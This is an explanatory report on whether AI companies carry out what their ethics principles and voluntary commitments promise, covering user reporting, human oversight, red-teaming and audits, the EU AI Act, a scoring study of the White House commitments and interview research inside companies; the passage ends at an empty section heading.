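# Do AI companies do what their ethics principles promise? The evidence on human oversight, user reporting, testing and audits

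## What companies promise and what would show that they do it

AI ethics principles are published statements by companies, governments and other bodies about how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Most are short and general, such as treating people fairly, protecting their privacy and keeping humans in control. A commitment is a narrower public promise to do a particular thing, such as letting outsiders test a model before its release, and it is voluntary unless a law requires it. AI companies have published many principles and commitments, and the European Union has written some of the same promises into law. It is hard for outsiders to check whether the companies keep them.

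Most of the early sets of principles appeared within about three years. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed AI ethics guidelines worldwide and found 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18, while universities, professional bodies and non-profits had issued many of the others. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, fairness in 68, responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

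The documents agreed less than those counts suggest. Jobin and colleagues found that they rarely defined responsibility and differed on whether developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry should bear it. A later review of 116 documents, for the Council of Europe (2020), similarly found that they agreed on generic principles but disagreed sharply about what to do in practice. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 200 documents. It also summarises earlier reviews, including one in which 69% of 36 documents had human control of technology as a theme and another in which only 9% of 21 documents proposed any technical way to put the principles into effect.

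Testing, audits and routes of appeal appear in the 84 guidelines, mostly as suggested ways to achieve broader goals. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main groups to suggest audits as a way of making AI more transparent, while companies tended to prefer technical solutions. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, complained that there were many guides but "very few systems" to check whether anyone complied with them. Researchers still disagree about whether principles change what companies do.

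### From principles to commitments and laws

A company can also rewrite its own principles without anyone's permission, as Google did in early 2025. Google had published its first set in 2018. As worded in its *AI Principles 2023 Progress Update* (2023), the company promised "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal", and said its technology would be subject to "appropriate human direction and control". In the current text, *AI Principles*, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" but does not mention explanations or appeal. It also dropped a pledge not to build technology whose purpose violates international law and human rights. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), called the reference to human rights that replaced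 this pledge "almost meaningless".

Commitments to a government are somewhat harder to withdraw quietly, and leading AI companies gave the White House a list of them in 2023. Laws are harder still to withdraw, and the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, turns several of the practices in the old guidelines into legal duties that take effect in stages. Since 2 August 2025, *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) has required developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to test them adversarially and document the tests.

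The Act's duty of human oversight comes later and covers systems classed as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. In June 2026 EU governments gave final approval to a delay. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those inside other products. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the change is in force. Until those dates, the Act leaves human oversight of such systems up to companies.

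Signing the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signatories can use their adherence to it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter, whose English text is on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is far more detailed than the companies' ethics principles. For example, it limits the number of days for which a company may delay publication of an outsider's findings.

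### Five practices, and the facts that would show them

A foundation model is a large AI model that can perform a wide range of tasks and that companies build into many products (the AI Act's term is "general-purpose AI model"). A developer makes a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a bank that puts another firm's chatbot on its website. A developer's promise often depends on the deployer, which decides, for example, whether employees have time to use the override button the developer built.

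User reporting lets users or outsiders tell a company that a system has produced something harmful or faulty. Flagging is a broader term for marking an output, an account or a model for review, whether by a user, an employee or an automated filter. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) contains a typical promise, to monitor products after launch in part by "actively soliciting user feedback". The EU code lists anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and bug bounties (payments to outsiders for reporting faults), but only as examples, so a company can sign the code without offering a bug bounty. Anyone can check that a report button exists, but showing that reporting works in practice would take internal records of how many reports arrived last month, how many of them a person read, how long that took, and which changes to the product followed.

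Human oversight means that people can understand, approve, stop or reverse what an AI system does, and that they actually do so. The AI Act describes it in unusual detail. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also includes the person affected by a decision in its definition, and says that person should be able to challenge the decision and get redress.

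Companies' promises of oversight are sometimes specific. Google promises that the AI agent in its Chrome browser will wait for the user's confirmation before it makes a payment, posts on social media or uses login details. (An AI agent is a product that carries out tasks in several steps by using software, websites or other tools.) An outsider can test this promise quickly by telling the agent to buy something. It is much harder to tell whether an employee who reviews a system's decisions all day is really overseeing it. If the reviewer almost never overrides the system, the system may be very accurate, or the reviewer may be approving everything unread. To find out which, someone has to add known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewer catches, or at least compare the time spent on each case with the time it takes to read one.

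Regular testing means that a developer tests a system again after each update and while people are using it, not just once before the first release. Signatories of the EU code promise lighter evaluations throughout a model's life at "appropriate trigger points", which they can define by time, by the computing power used in training or by who has access. They also promise a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies decide how much risk is acceptable under the code, but must set the threshold in advance and so cannot shift it when a release is near. A company could show that it had kept this promise by publishing dated results for every version, including small updates, and stating which result would have stopped the release. A record of a release that it did stop would be stronger evidence.

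Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, is an attempt to make a system fail or cause harm so that its developer finds the faults before somebody else exploits them. Google reports that one of its internal teams ran more than 350 of these exercises in 2025. That figure measures activity, and judging the practice also requires knowing who did the attacking and for how long, which version they attacked and with which safeguards on, how often they succeeded, and whether the same attacks still worked after the fix. Developers publish some of this in system cards, which are reports on a model's or product's abilities, risks and test results. EU law does not specify whether the attackers must be internal or external. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page refers to "internal or independent external testing".

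An independent audit is an examination against stated criteria by someone the audited company does not control. An outside expert who probes a model without stated criteria is testing it rather than auditing it, though the test may be more useful. A consultant whose client can rewrite the report is hardly independent. Google names Apollo Research among the "independent evaluators" that assessed its Gemini 3 model. Signatories of the EU code promise more. They agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no riskier than one already known to be safe. The code also contains a safe harbor, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith, and a company may not normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The facts to look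 for are who did the audit, who paid for it, what criteria it used, what the auditor could see, who had final say over the report, and what the company did in response.

Google promises "appropriate" oversight, and the code's signatories promise tests at "appropriate" points and an "adequate" number of evaluators. These promises are hard to break because the company initially decides what is appropriate or adequate. By contrast, a single payment without a confirmation would break the promise about payments in Chrome.

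### Four questions about any practice

There are four questions to ask about each of these practices: did the company promise it, does any document describe it, did anyone carry it out, and did it change anything? It is easy to mistake the answer to one for the answer to another.

A company might give its chatbot a "report" button but never read the reports. Its principles mention feedback mechanisms, so it has made a promise, and a help page explains where the button is and what it is for, so it has documented the practice. Whether it carries out the practice depends on how the practice is defined. The company does collect reports, since the button works and every click adds a row to a database, but it does not learn about faults from users, which is surely what the principles were meant to convey. The reports have had no effect, because nothing in the chatbot has changed as a result. Users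 cannot tell whether anyone reads their reports, because the same thank-you message appears either way.

Now suppose the company hires two people to read every report, and they pass the serious ones to engineers who have no time to act on them. The company is carrying out the practice, but it has no effect. A firm can also have an effective practice that it never promised. At a small firm with no published principles, one engineer might read every complaint and fix the fault within the week, but someone who searched the firm's documents for evidence of user reporting would find nothing.

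The EU code makes a similar distinction. At least every twelve months, signatories have to assess their "adherence" to their own safety framework, meaning whether they followed it, and its "adequacy", meaning whether its measures suit the risks. Adequacy is close to effect but not quite the same, since a company can judge a measure suitable without ever having observed it prevent anything. To establish an effect, somebody has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the practice.

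### What each kind of evidence can show

Disclosure scoring grades companies on their public documents, without inspecting their internal practice. It can compare many companies on the same questions, and it is good at finding promises that a company has never followed up in writing. It cannot show whether a company does what its documents describe, so the small firm with the diligent engineer would score zero and the company with the unread reports might score fairly well.

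In interviews and surveys, employees can describe things that companies are unlikely to publish, such as who reads the reports, who has the authority to delay a launch and where a process stalls. But their answers can show how common these things are only if the sample is large and well chosen, which it rarely is when the subject is sensitive. Morley and colleagues, for instance, had 54 survey responses and six interviews. They recruited for the survey through social media and mailing lists, and they say the sample was too small for statistically significant results. People may also describe their own conduct too favourably.

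In an official audit, a public body uses its legal powers to examine a company or the agency responsible for policing companies. Auditors can demand files that researchers can't see, so they can often establish whether the organization carried out a practice. But they can't show anything beyond their remit. If the law covers only one type of software, or requires only that a company file a certain document, a clean result shows only that the company met the rules for that software or filed that document.

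In an outside test, a researcher tries the agent, the chatbot or the report form and records what happens, without relying on the company's account. This can show how one version behaved on one day, which may be enough to check a promise like the one about payments. It cannot show why the system behaved that way, what the company does internally, or whether the next version will behave the same.

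Finally, an incident can show that a safeguard failed at least once, but not how often safeguards fail or what harms they prevented. Collections of incidents also have gaps. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, relies on human editors to review submissions, and Stanford HAI notes that its coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from news reports in many languages. Its coverage is wider, but it misses harms that no journalist wrote about. A rising count in either collection could mean that AI systems are getting worse, that more people are using them or that reporters are paying more attention, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

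## Sixteen companies scored on their promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration about how they would develop AI. The White House published the commitments in a three-page document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple signed in July 2024.

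The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack their models, to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. They also promised to encourage outsiders to find and report faults, to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, and to publish what their models can do, where they fail and what people should not use them for. The last two commitments, to research risks to society and to work on "society's greatest challenges", such as cancer and climate change, are less specific.

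The list includes adversarial testing and one kind of reporting by outsiders, but not independent audits or human oversight of an AI system's decisions. It promises outside testing for major releases of new models, but not for every update. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company whose models never surpassed GPT-4 had, strictly speaking, promised little about them. The September version was broader and applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

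### Thirty questions for each company

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text, which left them with 480 pairs of company and indicator to decide. (The method borrows from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an earlier scorecard for AI developers.)

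The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts, safety policies and bug bounty pages. They did not count press reports, leaks or outside analyses. They searched by hand first, then used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to look for anything they had missed. A company got a 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and a 0 if the documents fell short or there were none.

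Two of the four researchers separately scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and all four settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which seems a little generous because two people guessing at random on yes/no questions would agree about half the time. The 117 disputed pairs average about seven per company, and each is worth 3.3 percentage points of a company's total. OpenAI and Anthropic differ by a single indicator, so the gap between them means very little. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large for scoring disagreements to explain.

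Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the researchers chose one "flagship" per company. Some of the choices are debatable. They listed Gemini 1.0 for Google, although Google had released Gemini 1.5 well before the cut-off, and Phi-4 for Microsoft, although Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models.

### The scores

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Membership itself earned two points for sharing information, which accounts for only about seven percentage points of the gap.

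The averages for each commitment, as Wang and colleagues tabulate them, vary a great deal:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 23% |
| Third-party reporting | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

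Some of the figures differ within the paper. The abstract gives 17% for model-weight security, and the results section gives 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, which sells software built around other firms' models. The researchers gave it all three points for weight security by default because it does not develop frontier models itself. The 16 companies have 8 of 48 possible points (17%) without those three points and 11 (22.9%) with them. Palantir's own total is 37% in the text and 47% in the detailed table for the same reason. The overall average is also lower, at 52%, in the abstract of the version that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025.

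None of this changes the general picture, but the weighting has a larger effect. Public reporting, one of the easier commitments to score well on, accounts for seven of the 30 points. If all eight commitments count equally, the average falls to 49% and Microsoft moves ahead of Google.

### Testing, reporting and people with authority

Seven of the 16 companies got the point for internal red-teaming and eight for external red-teaming. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for covering all the risks on the White House's list, which includes weapons, cyberattacks, models that use tools or control physical systems, models that copy themselves, and social harms such as discrimination.

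Google, for example, scored 67% by earning two of three points. It earned the internal point because it had described a company-wide red team and its technical report on Gemini covered internal attacks on the model's security, safety and privacy. It earned the external point because it had taken part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public testing event, and had let a few independent groups probe its models. It did not earn the third point because the report did not show that anyone had tested the effects of tool use and interaction with other systems.

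Under the same rules, Salesforce scored zero for red-teaming despite reporting 19 internal exercises and two external ones. It did not show that the internal exercises covered misuse, social harms and national security, or that the external ones were organised enough to count as a "detailed" regime. Cohere earned its external point just by taking part in the public challenge. IBM got zero out of three for red-teaming but earned a point under public reporting for publishing its red-teaming results. Each decision follows from the written criteria, but a score of 0% does not show that a company does no testing, nor does 33% show that it tests more than Salesforce.

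The researchers may also have applied the criteria unevenly. Google lost the point for coverage because of tool use, but their explanation for giving Anthropic that point doesn't mention tool use or self-copying. It mentions national security, weapons, and trust and safety.

Eight companies scored zero on third-party reporting: Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Wang and colleagues connect the low scores to earlier research on how unclear company rules and the lack of a safe harbor discourage outside testers. But the 34% average understates how many companies kept this promise as written. The commitment was to set up bounties, contests or prizes for AI systems *or* to include AI systems in an existing bug bounty programme, and the researchers gave a separate point for each. Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta had extended existing programmes to AI and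 got 50%. If either is enough, half of the companies kept the promise.

The list does not include human oversight in the sense of the previous section, but one indicator comes close. The companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, which matters because test results are of little use if the people who see them cannot delay a launch. The researchers looked for a named team with the resources or authority to deal with risks, and found two. Google's team carried out ethics reviews before products launched, and Inflection's could block malicious users. The researchers did not count OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee because OpenAI's documents did not mention a trust and safety team, which is a rather literal reading. Still, 14 of the 16 companies had published nothing that convinced the researchers that such a team had real power.

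### Does silence mean that nothing happened?

One objection to this scoring is that a company can keep a promise without publishing evidence that it did. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. A company that guards its model weights well might also have good reasons not to explain how.

Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have kept promises without leaving public evidence. They argue that the commitments were public and prominent, that companies had spoken in favour of transparency, and that scoring only companies' own publications is fair because each company controls what it publishes. They add that at least one company met each indicator on weight security, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. This is a good argument that companies should publish more, but a score of zero still doesn't show that a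 company did nothing, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

The companies' own replies give some evidence on how often the zeros are wrong. In December 2024 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked signatories what they had done to keep their commitments. The replies arrived in January 2025, too late for the scoring, and the Center later released them in a file that opens with an email from Ellen Schrantz (2025) of Amazon. Inflection, which had scored zero on all three indicators for weight security, described encrypted model weights and extra background checks for the staff who handle them. Stability AI, which had scored zero for internal red-teaming, dated its internal programme to June 2024, six months before the cut-off. Amazon had scored zero for external red-teaming but wrote that it had worked with other companies on ways to test its models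 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

If these accounts are true, at least some of the zeros went to companies that had done the work but not disclosed it. Nobody checked the accounts, though, and some of them support the low scores. Inflection, for example, promised external testing in July 2023, but eighteen months later it wrote that it was "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams" in evaluating its models.

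The objection is also much stronger for some commitments than for others. A company can encrypt its weights in secret, but outsiders have to know that an open bug bounty exists and what it covers. Invitation-only programmes are a partial exception. Cohere had one but got no credit for it, because it had disclosed so little about what the programme did. The objection doesn't apply at all to public reporting, because the companies had promised to publish. The study's clearest evidence of broken promises is probably that only five of the 16 signatories (Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) had published the results of the adversarial testing they used to judge whether a model was fit for release, as all had committed to do. Google had described three kinds of external testing without giving the results.

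### Vague promises and free points

Some commitments were worded so loosely that almost anything could satisfy them. For example, the companies committed "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, without saying how much would be enough. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers question whether commitments this general mean anything.

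A yes/no score also doesn't measure how well a company does something. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signings, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said the promise on third-party reporting was worded so loosely that a company could arguably keep it with a bounty programme that left out many of its models' faults. He said Google, Microsoft and Meta all excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Microsoft still scored 100% on third-party reporting, as did OpenAI. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a point for including problems with its models in its programme, but Stein-Perlman said the programme excluded them. Transformer also cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of the model GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI's 100% for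 red-teaming is based on a later model, o1, but the three indicators would not have distinguished rushed testing from careful testing.

Companies also earned points for promises that did not apply to them. Eight of the 16 had no flagship model that produced audio or images, and each got all four points for marking such content. This is largely why the average for this commitment is 92%. Inflection got 100%, though it told the Brennan Center that it had no formal watermarking system yet. Palantir received seven of its 14 points by default, four for marking content and three for securing model weights. It got no default points for red-teaming, where it scored zero. Leaving out promises that did not apply to a company would lower the overall average from 53% to about 50%, and Palantir's score from 47% to about 30%.

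Companies received default points partly because very different companies signed the same list of commitments. Palantir told the Brennan Center that most of the commitments were meant for developers of foundation models, and that developing such models was not its main business. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments write separate commitments for different kinds of company, specify what counts as keeping them, and ask for public progress reports.

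### The missing "before"

Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had changed anything. Nobody scored the companies on the same indicators before they signed, and some of the points are for things they were already doing. Meta earned two of its points for a climate research partnership and a free course on deep learning, both documented in 2022. Salesforce's point for protecting children is based on a document from 2019.

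The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Signing two months earlier is unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business already fitted the commitments better, which seems right. To find an effect of signing, someone would have to apply the 30 indicators to documents from before July 2023, and ideally also to developers that never signed, which include xAI as far as is publicly known.

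In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done to keep their promises, and all but Inflection answered. According to the Benton Institute's summary of her article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, the companies were doing more red-teaming and watermarking, but it was unclear whether they would have done so anyway. Heikkilä found less progress on sharing information, reporting by outsiders and public reporting.

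The good news Heikkilä reported on red-teaming covered only the first seven companies to sign. In the later study, those seven earned 57% of the available points for red-teaming. The other nine, which had published much less about their testing, earned 19%, so the average was 35%. Reports about "the AI companies" are often about only the handful of largest developers.

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) used companies' own accounts to rate 27 of them on a different set of promises, an accord on deceptive AI content in elections that they had signed in Munich in February 2024. Unlike the White House study, it marked commitments that did not fit a company's products as "not applicable", so the lack of a content policy did not affect a chip designer's rating. The companies had three opportunities to report on their progress, but on average they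 addressed only about two thirds of their commitments. Many of the answers were too vague to assess. X, for instance, wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific measures. The Brennan Center took every claim at face value, so the results, if anything, overstate how well the companies did. They also weaken the objection about silence a little, because somebody had asked the companies directly and many still did not say what they had done.

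### After the Biden administration

The White House commitments have no end date. The signatories said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but that did not undo the commitments, because they were the companies' own promises. There was never a mechanism to monitor them or a penalty for breaking them.

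FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked all 16 companies after the November 2024 election whether they would keep their promises. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI and Amazon talked about working with the new administration or with policymakers in general, and Salesforce talked about continuing to create "guardrails". IBM argued against mandatory third-party audits. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

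## What research inside companies has found

The White House scores came entirely from what companies chose to publish, but since 2019 researchers have also done many studies that ask the people who do the work. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build or manage AI products at companies. "Responsible AI" is the industry's usual name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and similar concerns. The review found that companies do more of this work than before, but that the people doing it often lack the training, time and authority to do it well.

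The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and then followed citations until they found nothing new. They accepted only peer-reviewed studies whose authors had collected data from industry practitioners, for example through interviews, surveys or workshops. The search ended in August 2025, and two thirds of the papers date from 2023 or later.

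Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they were reviewing. They describe growing use of fairness toolkits, one of which Microsoft created. These connections don't look like a serious problem, because the review is quite critical of companies, but its list of obstacles is probably a little more trustworthy than its account of progress.

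### From lone advocates to assigned roles

In the studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work until a researcher asked. Some believed their work raised no such issues. Fairness testing means checking whether a system works worse for some groups than for others. When it happened, it was usually because one developer cared about the subject or because the company had been embarrassed in public. Practitioners described finding biases by chance, or starting an informal assessment after a chat at the water cooler.

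Deng and colleagues report that this changed from about 2023. Companies created jobs such as AI ethics specialist and responsible AI engineer. More teams had their own procedures for fairness testing, and some considered bias when deciding what to build. Many practitioners in the early studies had never heard of open-source fairness toolkits, but practitioners in later studies were adapting them to their own products. Record-keeping also became more routine, and for some employees it counted towards their performance targets.

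Four of the recent studies describe practitioners who log failures that users have reported and build internal databases of them, so that teams can see how a system behaves in different settings. Somebody must therefore be reading at least some of the reports, which is better than having a report button that nobody monitors. The review gives no figures for how many of the logged failures were fixed.

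The trend is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Most of the evidence comes from comparing what different people told different researchers in different years. Once companies had created specialist jobs, researchers could interview more specialists, who naturally describe more established procedures. One of the review's main examples of established fairness testing is a study of fairness specialists. Ordinary developers interviewed in the same year might have described very different practices.

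The best before-and-after comparison in the review is a 2025 study by Vaast, who interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners thought people had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Interviewing the same people twice avoids the problem of changing samples, but the interviews are evidence of attitudes and provide little evidence of what anyone did.

The studies also rely heavily on interviews, which 106 of the 161 used, with an average of 27 participants. Surveys were used in 28. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and asks about what they are doing, and only two ran controlled experiments. Someone who tells an interviewer that fairness testing is routine may be right only about their own team. With so few experiments, the studies provide little evidence on whether the testing made any product less harmful.

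The studies also have gaps in coverage. Only nine included participants from Asia. The review gives the share with participants from the United States as about 80% in one place and 38% in another, so it is unclear how heavily the findings depend on American companies. Most of the studies concern older machine learning, such as systems that score or classify people, and few concern generative AI. Researchers therefore know least about daily practice at the companies whose promises get the most attention, and Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that future researchers should study.

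### Training, tools and time

More than 120 of the papers report that practitioners, including those whose job is responsible AI, lack the expertise they need. Without that expertise, their work can be useless. In one study, developers who worried that a model was biased by sex removed that information from the data, but a model can still pick up on related details. In another, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one measured, then used the metrics they had picked to argue that their model was fair. Such a company could truthfully report that it had tested for fairness, and an outsider who scored its documents could not tell that the test was worthless.

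The tools are part of the problem. In more than 100 papers, researchers found that guidelines and toolkits were too general for the work people were doing. Fairness toolkits mostly evaluate a finished model's predictions, so they do little to help people choose or label data. Their designers also had simple classifications in mind, such as whether to approve a loan, so the toolkits are little help to a team that wants to know whether its chatbot manipulates people emotionally or invents facts. Generative AI has also made the training problem worse, because it can produce so many different outputs that practitioners struggle to define a fair one.

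Responsible AI work is short of time and staff almost everywhere. Teams usually have to fit it into schedules and budgets set by product teams, and some practitioners said this meant they could check for bias only superficially. The shortage is worse at start-ups, since many are struggling to survive and have no dedicated team. Legal pressure doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A few studies of finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply, found that organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people who knew how to do it.

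### Why friendly product teams still say no

Sociologists call a gap between an organisation's formal policies and what happens in practice "decoupling". In the simplest form, managers announce a policy and staff carry on as before. A head teacher, for instance, can introduce a new way of teaching but is not in the classroom to see whether anyone uses it. In the other form, staff follow the policy, but it contributes little to the intended result. An AI company would show the first form if it promised a test and never ran it, and the second if it ran the test but ignored the results.

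For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. The product teams that ethics workers dealt with were mostly friendly and said they wanted to help. But senior leaders set launch dates, product managers controlled the time and money, and promotions depended on measures such as revenue or monthly users. A fairness evaluation that delayed a launch therefore went against the interests of everyone who had to agree to it, and the ethics workers usually had no power to insist.

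One interviewee had interned on a team that proposed slowing down parts of a social platform to reduce harm. To win the argument, the team had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by slowing things down. The intern never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. The company also reorganised so often that the team had three bosses in three months. Each reorganisation could undo the personal relationships that ethics workers relied on in place of authority.

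Some interviewees got results through persuasion. One very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. But the outcome then depended on who was on the team, and objecting loudly could damage a person's career. A small minority of interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of a project and a committee's approval for sensitive uses. They mostly thought this worked well.

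It is hard to say whether these 25 people were typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. Frustrated employees may have been more willing to talk, but those with the worst experiences may also have been the most afraid to. As a small check, the researchers asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company. Six acquaintances are a small sample, but if ethics teams routinely reviewed products, more than one of these managers should have heard of them.

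### Minimum viable ethics

If the main problem is a lack of formal procedures, companies that have them should do much better. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) offers some evidence on this, based on interviews between February and July 2023 with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies. Some of the companies had well-developed procedures, and others were just starting.

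At the more advanced companies, a product had to pass a responsible AI review before release, alongside the usual reviews for privacy and security. Product teams had to submit risk assessments and test results. Reviewers could require essential changes before release and leave others for later. Some interviewees said senior leaders read the documents closely enough to point out results that looked cherry-picked. These accounts are some of the best evidence in the interview studies that companies carry out the practices they describe.

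The ethics teams had far more control over finding problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem barely affects the product team, whereas fixing it may delay the launch or remove a feature. One scientist joined the work on a major product three months before its launch and recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." This happened at a company with clear guidelines and established release procedures. The scientist also described a dispute over a generative AI product, in which the ethics team wanted to block certain kinds of sensitive requests and answers. The product team refused because the feature was a selling point, but it accepted the ethics team's stricter recommendations for other parts of the system, where the two teams disagreed less.

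Ahlawat and colleagues use "minimum viable ethics" to describe a narrow kind of ethics that survives in a company because it serves some other purpose. The term plays on "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company can release. Product teams acted on a concern when a lawyer could connect it to a law, when fixing it also improved the product, or when there was a public crisis. One product manager said there was "virtually no way" to get fairness work done if the problem posed no legal risk and fixing it would noticeably hurt the product. Teams also found it difficult to justify spending time on problems that affected only a small group of users.

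Interviewees from different companies said that some of the faults that made the news after generative AI products came out were known inside the company before release, and the company released the product anyway. This may sometimes be defensible. A few interviewees thought that a team cannot foresee every fault and has to learn from how people use a product. But even when a company truthfully says it tested a product, users learn little about whether it fixed what it found.

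Many of the interviewees said they didn't know how product teams made their final decisions, so they may have underestimated or overestimated their own influence. The interviews also took place during a period of layoffs, when ethics teams felt especially insecure, and before much of the progress that Deng and colleagues describe. Some of the newest studies in the review, from 2024 and 2025, still report that companies put product launches first, which suggests that new job titles have not solved this problem.

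### Testing, audits and contact with users

The 161 studies cover fairness testing much more than adversarial testing. In some recent studies, companies recruit users to help test, audit or red-team a product because users find faults that staff miss. Companies usually do this late, after the team has settled the main features, and often through a go-between such as a researcher who studies how people use the product. Practitioners who wanted to involve outsiders in red-teaming were often unsure who had to approve it and what safeguards it needed. Some leaders were reluctant to let outsiders see unreleased features.

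Many teams rely on customer-support channels for ordinary complaints. These channels were not designed to collect reports of unfairness or harm, so the reports that reach the responsible AI team tend to be incomplete and second-hand. In some companies, though, customer service and trust and safety staff now pass reported incidents to the people who audit the system.

Internal testers may not get proper access either. One employee whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed could not get a test version that matched what customers would use, and had to write scripts to scrape the product's output, much as an outsider would.

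Deng and colleagues find that internal audits are becoming more common, partly because companies expect regulation. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of algorithm auditors by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, in which 80% said they had made recommendations that were never implemented. This shows that audit recommendations are not always followed, but not that companies ignore most audits, because an auditor with a single ignored recommendation would count towards the 80%. Deng and colleagues also argue that an outside audit is not truly independent if the company pays for it and sets the terms. Some companies have set up boards to review their algorithms, but these are still rare and often lack clear authority.

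### What companies report in surveys

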